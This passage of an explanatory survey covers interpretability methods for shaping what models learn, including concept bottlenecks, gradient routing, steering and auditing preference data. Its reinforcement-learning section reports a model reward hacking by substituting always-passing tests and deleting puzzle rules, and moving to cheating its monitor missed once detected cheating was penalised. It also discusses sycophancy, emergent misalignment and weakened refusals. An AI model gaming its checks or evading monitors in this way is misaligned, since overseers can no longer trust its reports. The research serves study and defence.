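With a concept bottleneck, people can correct the model by deleting a whole concept instead of marking individual images. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tried this with six computer science graduate students. The models had learned their concepts without concept labels, and each concept was shown as patches of training images in one type of model and as words in the other. The students marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task, such as "beach" or "forest" for telling waterbirds from landbirds.

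Deletion may not be enough. The remaining concepts may still carry information about the background, or the model may have depended so heavily on the background that it has little else to use. Ordinary retraining can bring the shortcut back, because the training images still contain it. Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, therefore changes the training data. It first uses the deleted concepts to score how much of the unwanted background each image contains. It then shuffles the labels, which breaks their link to the background, and trains a classifier to tell real combinations of background and label from shuffled ones. Each image gets the weight

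u = η / (1 − η)

where η is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the combination came from the shuffled data.

Suppose half the birds are waterbirds and 90% of each type appear against the matching background. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the real data but 25% of the shuffled data, so each gets a weight of 25/5 = 5. Waterbirds on water make up 45% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data, so each gets a weight of 25/45, or about 0.56. CBDebug also blends unwanted concepts into images with low weights while keeping their original labels, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water.

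The table gives accuracy on whichever group of images the model handled worst, such as waterbirds on land. The second task was to tell cats from dogs, and the shortcut was whether the scene was indoors or outdoors.

| Model | Birds, word concepts | Birds, image patches | Cats and dogs, word concepts | Cats and dogs, image patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 71.9% | 84.5% | 52.4% |
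| After deletion | 13.9% | 74.4% | 73.9% | 55.0% |
| After deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 72.5% | 84.4% | 53.3% |
| After deletion and CBDebug | 51.9% | 79.4% | 89.3% | 57.3% |

In the bird model with word concepts, ordinary retraining replaced the deleted background concepts with new ones, including "water" and "bamboo". After CBDebug, the model's main concepts were features of the birds, such as "duck-like body". But the results for that model had a standard deviation of 16 points between sessions.

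The students largely agreed about which image patches to delete (97.9% agreement for birds and 82.4% for cats and dogs), but much less about words (51.4% and 44.8%). An older language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, could do the same job with word concepts, and CBDebug then raised the worst-group accuracy for birds to 58.3%. But these shortcuts were easy to recognise, because Enouen and Galhotra chose datasets with known shortcuts, included some suspicious concepts in the word lists, and explained the problem to the students beforehand. An expert looking for an unknown shortcut would have a harder task.

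### Extra information inside a concept

A concept's value can carry information that its name does not suggest, a problem researchers call concept leakage. In the knee example, joint training might lead g to output 0.9 for a bone spur in a knee with other signs of severe arthritis and 0.6 for a spur in an otherwise healthy knee. Both values mean "spur present" to a radiologist, but f can use the difference to predict the grade more accurately. If the radiologist then sets the value to 1, f will treat the knee as a severe case, even if it is otherwise healthy.

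A small λ makes this more likely. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on the knee X-rays with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, replacing its concepts with the true values slightly increased the error. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which uses the same X-rays and birds, also states that its results depend heavily on λ. Independent training removes one cause of leakage, because f learns only from true concepts and cannot learn a code hidden in g's predictions. In Koh and colleagues' tests, the independent model had the lowest error after all ten knee concepts were corrected, though before any corrections its error was slightly higher than that of the other two models.

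Independent training does not guarantee that g detects a concept from the right evidence. In the bird data, every bird of a species has the same concept labels, even if its wings are hidden in the photograph. A network could therefore learn to predict wing colour from the shape of the beak and still have high concept accuracy.

Bottlenecks offer some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then changed the pairings for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test images wrong, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottleneck models. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appears against many backgrounds and no single background predicts it well.

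### Missing concepts

If the list of concepts omits something the task needs, f can't make up for it. Developers can add a side channel, a second path that carries information from the input straight to the answer. This restores accuracy but weakens people's control. A radiologist might set "bone spur" to 0 while the side channel still passes on evidence of a spur.

The alternative is to find the missing concept and add it to the list. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to detect some missing concepts. In its example, someone who believes the Earth is flat describes every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. Moving towards one pole should always mean moving away from the other, but someone who descends below the surface of a round Earth gets closer to both. The missing concept, depth, makes the two known ones appear to contradict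 each other.

To find such contradictions in a network, Parisini and colleagues compare the directions of the known concepts with features from a sparse autoencoder. Their measure of similarity gives more weight to directions that affect the answer of an ordinary network trained on the same task. Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to one of the autoencoder's features. The three are in conflict, or "frustrated", if

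sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

In the example, Z is negative because the two distances oppose each other. Depth opposes both, so S₁ and S₂ are negative and their product is positive.

The researchers simulated a task of predicting whether a buried treasure lies within a certain radius. Across 50 simulations of each world, the frustration score was significantly higher on a round Earth than on a flat one. A similarity measure that ignored the task did not distinguish them. Depth also matters for finding treasure on a flat Earth, but there it is unrelated to the other two distances and creates no contradiction. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that the developers' list is complete.

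### Right answers with the wrong meanings

Some systems learn concepts without labels for them. A neural network assigns a meaning to each image, fixed rules combine the meanings, and the network is trained only to make the result obey the rules. Such a network can satisfy every rule while assigning the wrong meanings, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, illustrate this with images of the digits 0 to 3. The network must use each digit as a label exactly once, and there are two rules. The labels for images of 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must the labels for images of 1 and 2. These are three of the assignments that work:

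| Assignment | Label for images of 0 | For images of 1 | For images of 2 | For images of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 swapped | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All four wrong | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

There are eight possible assignments of labels to images. Images of 0 can have any of the four labels, which determines the label for images of 3, and the two remaining labels can go either way. Like the many explanations of the XOR network, the eight assignments fit all the evidence equally well, but they differ on new tasks. For example, a network that has swapped 1 and 2 would compute 0 + 1 as 2.

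The method that Takemura and colleagues published in April 2026 checks the rules before anyone relies on the network. It uses a logic solver to confirm that the intended meanings of the concepts satisfy the rules, then searches for any other assignment of meanings that also satisfies them. If there is none, the rules determine the meanings. Otherwise, a repair step picks a concept whose meaning differs between the two assignments, fixes it to the intended meaning, and searches again. In the digit example, requiring images of 1 to have the label 1 also settles the label for images of 2 and leaves two possible assignments. Then requiring images of 0 to have the label 0 leaves only the intended one.

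Checking only whether any two labels can be swapped is quicker but not sufficient. Suppose the only requirement is that each of three labels is one more than the label before it, with 0 following 2. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all meet this requirement, but swapping two labels in any of them violates it.

Takemura and colleagues applied the method to eight benchmark tasks, requiring each label to have exactly one use. The rules determined the labels' meanings in only two tasks, both based on arithmetic with handwritten digits. Two others allowed a single wrong assignment, and the remaining four allowed thousands. Each search took about half a second or less, although it stopped after 10,000 assignments. For the last four tasks, the researchers derived the rules from two to eight artificial examples, so a full training set might rule out many of the wrong meanings.

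The repair step succeeded on six of the eight tasks when several concepts could share a label. The two failures are puzzling because each round fixes the meaning of a new concept, so the procedure should finish once it has fixed them all, and neither task has more than 21 concepts. For one set of driving scenes, the repair succeeded only after fixing the meanings of all 21 concepts. In such a case, the rules don't help determine the meanings, and people have to supply every one, as the radiologists did when they labelled the knee X-rays.

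## Can people limit what a model learns by acting on its representations?

The rules that Takemura and colleagues repaired constrain a network only through the labels it outputs. Researchers can also act on the network's activations during training. They can train chosen activations to behave like the variables of a task model, or try to stop an unwanted concept from shaping the weights.

### Training a network to follow a task model

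Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned interchange interventions, the swaps used to test a task model, into a training method called interchange intervention training (IIT). They decide in advance which activations should play the role of a variable, then adjust the network's weights to minimise

L = Σ Loss(H_swap(b, s), N_swap(b, s))

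H_swap is the task model's answer after a swap between base b and source s, and N_swap is the network's answer after the same swap. Unlike DAS, IIT fixes the variable's location and changes the network. If the loss reaches zero, the task model is a causal abstraction of the network.

Their smallest example is a network that answers "true" only if p and q are both 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

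h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It is right on all four inputs. But suppose h₁ is meant to stand for p. Copying h₁ from the input (1, 0) into the run on (0, 1) should give "true", and the sum is only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way. One training step on a single failed swap corrected all six without changing the network's ordinary answers.

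A harder test used grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. During training, some digits never appeared in some corners (for instance, 1, 2 and 3 never appeared at the top right), and the test used the missing combinations.

| Training method | Test accuracy | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus predicting each digit from its activations | 0% | 20.5% |
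| Ordinary, plus new images made by swapping corners | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| IIT, plus predicting each digit | 96.0% | 96.6% |

IIT did this well only when the swaps also moved activations between corners, which taught the network that a digit means the same thing wherever it appears. Without swaps between corners, test accuracy was 0.09%. The new images gave the network much the same information and came within about three points of IIT, so most of the gain seems to come from knowing the structure of the task rather than from acting on activations.

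The two approaches differed more on the sentence pairs that BERT had earlier solved only in part. Extra data raised BERT's accuracy to 100% but left its IIA very low, while IIT brought both close to 100%. Adding data could therefore be enough for someone who only wants right answers, but IIT is needed to get a variable that people can find and edit. IIT did poorly in a grid world where a network had to follow commands in a direction it had not practised. The network got 0.26% of the action sequences right when trained with IIT alone, and 14.7% when IIT was combined with the prediction task.

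*Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* (2022) later used IIT to give language models that read word pieces some knowledge of individual letters. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) used it to build a causal graph into glucose forecasts for people with type 1 diabetes. In both cases, people could write down a model of the task. Nobody can do that for a general assistant, so most work on language models only tries to keep one named concept out of the model.

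### Keeping a trait out during fine-tuning

Models often learn more from training data than developers want. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted it to learn to answer in French without developing emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly in general.

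Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes the unwanted concept from the activations during training. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together represent the concept, each activation h in the residual stream becomes

h′ = h − VVᵀh

The method removes those directions both when the model computes its answer and when the training algorithm computes the changes to the weights, so the model can't reduce its error by using them.

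Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed the same year, does nearly the opposite. It adds the direction v of the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, with strength c, and takes it away afterwards:

h′ = h + cv

If the added vector already makes the model flatter its users, flattery in the training data causes little error and therefore little change to the weights. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea without altering the activations. Developers include an instruction to misbehave in the training prompts and leave it out later. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, recommend this method as simpler because it changes only the prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same main title, describe the instruction as explaining away the apparent intent of the data.

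Riché and colleagues compared these methods on nine combinations of wanted and unwanted traits, in five model families. On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting balanced suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one better than CAFT did. Their own method did better still. It trains a small add-on to show the unwanted trait, attaches it during the main training, and discards it at the end. But the confidence intervals were wide, and methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly tended to lose more of the wanted one.

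Inoculation prompting did badly when no prompt could bring out the trait, as with hate speech that a safety-trained model refuses to write. Preventative steering worked in two of three such cases. After training with inoculation prompting, an instruction that resembled the original prompt, or even negated it, could bring the trait back.

Steering changes more than the unwanted trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, the models scored 89% to 100% for the trait. With the strongest preventative steering, they still scored 70% to 95% for hallucination, and 28% to 76% for sycophancy. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, moved by at most 2.1 points in any series of tests, which would have looked reassuring on its own.

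Refusals changed far more. As Tang and colleagues increased the steering against hallucination, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the benchmark HarmBench fell from 72.3% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 61% to 22% for Llama-3.1-8B. This improvement was unintended, and it may only mean that steering undid damage from the hallucination data, which seems to have weakened refusals. Steering against sycophancy had small, mixed effects. On Llama, the success rate of attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench, while results on another benchmark improved slightly. Each figure comes from a single training run, so noise could explain the small changes but probably not the large ones.

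### Choosing where a model learns

CAFT and preventative steering both need a direction for the concept before training starts. Gradient routing needs only some labelled examples. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, take the gradient, the signal that determines how each weight changes in training, and multiply it by a mask α as it passes back through the network:

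routed gradient = α × ordinary gradient

The mask depends on the example. A part of the network learns from the example as usual when α = 1 and learns nothing from it when α = 0. Developers can therefore confine everything a model learns from certain examples to a reserved set of neurons, then delete those neurons after training.

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing as a way to keep a small model from learning about forests. They trained the model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. When every forest story was labelled, filtering those stories out of the training data protected best against relearning. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's knowledge of forests than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories.

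Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to absorption. Once the reserved neurons have learned something about forests, they also help predict the unlabelled forest stories, which leaves less for the other neurons to learn. In a larger model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one number in the residual stream, and that number also came to represent Oregon, Sacramento and Los Angeles.

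Deleting the neurons reserved for one topic can also damage what a model has learned about others. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, researchers routed 20 words related to virology to reserved neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The damage was greater on biology only after a little more training on web text. After that training and an attempt to restore the biology with two examples, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on the biology texts and 0.03 above on web text.

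Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. For a given level of general knowledge, their model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. This required about 6% more computing. The removal was also harder to undo than that of a standard method that suppresses knowledge after training. Restoring the lost biology took 92 million words and word pieces of training text, compared with 13 million for the standard method. However, a model that had never read the biology articles, because of strict filtering, also needed 92 million, so the routed model was no harder to retrain.

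The strongest case for routing comes from reinforcement learning. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve arithmetic puzzles and return both a solution and a test to check it. The model was rewarded if its solution passed its own test, so it could cheat by substituting a test that always passes or by deleting the rule that each number may be used only once. An automatic monitor detected the first kind of cheating but missed the second.

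When the researchers deducted reward for detected cheating, the model stopped substituting tests and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of its answers. A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model had stopped cheating. With routing, the monitor only decided which neurons could learn from an answer and did not affect the reward. The model learned to substitute tests in up to 38% of its answers, but it almost never cheated in any way after the researchers deleted the reserved neurons. The share of puzzles it solved was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting reduced the cheating but did not end it.

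Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties fail, and do not estimate how common such tasks are. One reason for the result may be that a model with one easy way to cheat does not need to find another. In other settings, the reserved neurons may learn useful skills that the deletion then removes. What they learn from detected cheating may also not cover undetected cheating.

### Reading a preference dataset before training

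All these methods start from a concept that someone already wants to exclude. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, Goodfire, June 2026) also tries to identify which concepts need excluding. It studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The main dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 such pairs, too many for anyone to read.

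Their audit uses the features of a sparse autoencoder:

1. Group features that tend to be active together. This gave 814 groups, such as one for texts about Judaism and Christianity.
2. Sort the answer pairs into 512 topics, according to the features active in either answer.
3. For each pair and each group of features, compute u, the number of features active only in the chosen answer minus the number active only in the rejected one, divided by the size of the group.
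4. Compare the average of u within a topic with its average everywhere else:

Δ = mean u (inside the topic) − mean u (outside it)

Suppose a group has ten features, and in one pair four of them are active only in the chosen answer and one only in the rejected answer. Then u = 0.3. If u averages 0.3 on one topic and 0.1 elsewhere, Δ is 0.2, and training should push the model towards those features on that topic. We subtract the average elsewhere because chosen answers may be longer in general and so activate more features of every kind. Step 2 ignores which answer was chosen so that the preference isn't built into the topics.

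Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci to check the forecasts. The predicted feature changes accounted for most of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A second version of the audit, which starts from features of the prompt, did less well (R² = 0.58), partly because many of its groups covered only about 0.1% of the data. Both checks used prompts from Dolci, so they show less about how the model would change on unfamiliar prompts.

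The audit unexpectedly found that some pairs rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did refuse fewer of them. Other pairs rewarded questionable fan fiction, flattering replies to people with speculative theories of physics, and web links in answers on sensitive topics. Almost all of these links were invented.

### Subtracting a concept from the reward

To remove such a concept, Bhalla and colleagues start from a standard result about training with rewards. Let π₀(y|x) be the original model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) the reward. Training looks for probabilities π that earn a high average reward without moving too far from π₀, with β setting the price of moving. The best solution is

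π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Training thus reweights the answers the model could already give. If the reward is a sum of scores for separate concepts, each concept multiplies an answer's probability by its own factor, and removing a concept means cancelling its factor. Bhalla and colleagues describe four ways to do this:

- Data filtering deletes the examples, or just the words, in which the concept accounts for the preference.
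- Inoculation prompting asks for the concept in the training prompt.
- Steering adds the concept's direction to the activations during training.
- Reward shaping subtracts the concept's score s from the reward, with strength λ: r′ = r − λs.

In an example of reward shaping, three answers are equally likely at first and β = 1. The reward gives one point for correctness and, by mistake, one for flattery. The flattering answer has s = 1 and the others have s = 0.

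| Answer | r | Probability with λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 9% | 16% | 21% |
| Correct, plain | 1 | 24% | 42% | 58% |
| Correct, flattering | 2 | 67% | 42% | 21% |

With λ = 1, flattery no longer brings any advantage, and a correct plain answer is still e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as a wrong one. With λ = 2, the model learns to avoid flattery, but the chance of a correct answer falls from 84% to 79%, because the only flattering answer was also correct. These figures assume that s measures only flattery. If the detector also responded to ordinary politeness, polite answers would become less likely too.

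DPO has no explicit reward, so the correction goes into the loss for each pair:

L = −log σ(βΔ + λΔs)

Δ is the increase in the chosen answer's log probability during training minus the increase in the rejected answer's, and Δs is the chosen answer's concept score minus the rejected answer's. At the start of training, Δ is 0. If λΔs is also 0, a pair's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. If λΔs = 2, it is proportional to 1 − σ(2) ≈ 0.12, so a pair whose preference the concept already explains changes the weights about a quarter as much.

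### Planted traits and real ones

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the four methods on traits they had planted. They rewrote about 5% of the data in both fine-tuning and DPO to make the model cheerful, formal, overconfident, unwilling to take sides, or prone to bring up goblins. This was enough to teach every trait, and goblins appeared in half of the sampled answers to one set of benchmark tasks. All four methods reduced the traits, but filtering individual words was less reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence, which, unlike the goblin trait, has no particular word to remove.

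The ranking of methods changed when the target was formatting the model had learned from Dolci, such as bold text, tables and emojis. These occupy short stretches of text, and word filtering and reward shaping worked best on them. Targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, because many detectors responded to decorated text in general. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective but removed less formatting, possibly because the dictionary splits bold text into several features and the researchers used only some of them.

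Reward shaping restored refusals of harmful requests most consistently across four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. With a larger λ, it could raise refusals above their original level, whereas filtering could only stop the model from learning to refuse less. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped it from this test.

Of the narrower problems, only the invented links showed a statistically reliable improvement, even with the best method for each problem. Filtering out the questionable fan fiction did not stop the model from writing more of it after DPO. The researchers found many more such stories in the data from the earlier fine-tuning stage, and suspect that other creative writing in the DPO data reinforced the behavior.

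### When the behaviour finds another route

Intervening on one direction does not constrain the rest of the activation. Bhalla and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to strengthen refusals by steering during training on the chosen answers. Some of those answers complied with harmful requests, so the steering opposed the data. After training, the refusal direction had less effect on the model, and a direction recomputed from the trained model was also weakened, though less so. Steering on the rejected answers, where it did not oppose the data, worked better.

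*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes a similar problem with edits made before further training. The researchers built a steering edit into a model's weights, either to remove refusals or to shorten answers, and then fine-tuned the model. The old behaviour returned, even though fine-tuning reversed less than 0.3% of the edit on average. Fine-tuning had apparently restored the behaviour by bypassing the edit, so someone who checked only the edited direction would have thought the edit was intact.

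People also have to notice the right concept. For the planted traits, the researchers knew what to look for and built a detector from examples made for the purpose. In the audit, a language model labelled the groups of features and people browsed the examples. A habit would not reach the top of the list if the autoencoder had no feature for it or if it appeared in too few pairs.

### Would changing the data or the reward be enough?

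Developers can address some of these problems without looking inside the model. Bhalla and colleagues measured formatting with a simple text search, and a developer could subtract the same count from the reward. If every unwanted example has a label, leaving those examples out of training is simpler than routing and at least as hard to reverse. For the fan fiction, the obvious next step is to clean the earlier training data.

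Internal detectors are more useful for concepts like flattery or overconfidence, which a word list can't capture. But another language model could also score answers for flattery, so an internal detector is worth using only if it needs less compute or is more accurate. The audit is easier to justify because it suggests concepts that developers had not thought to score.

Reward shaping with an internal detector also has the same form as the penalty that taught Ward and colleagues' model to cheat undetected. Bhalla and colleagues largely avoided that danger because the answers in DPO are fixed in advance, so the model can't try out new ones that the detector misses. In reinforcement learning the model can try new answers, and a detector that reads activations may miss some of them, just as Ward's monitor did.
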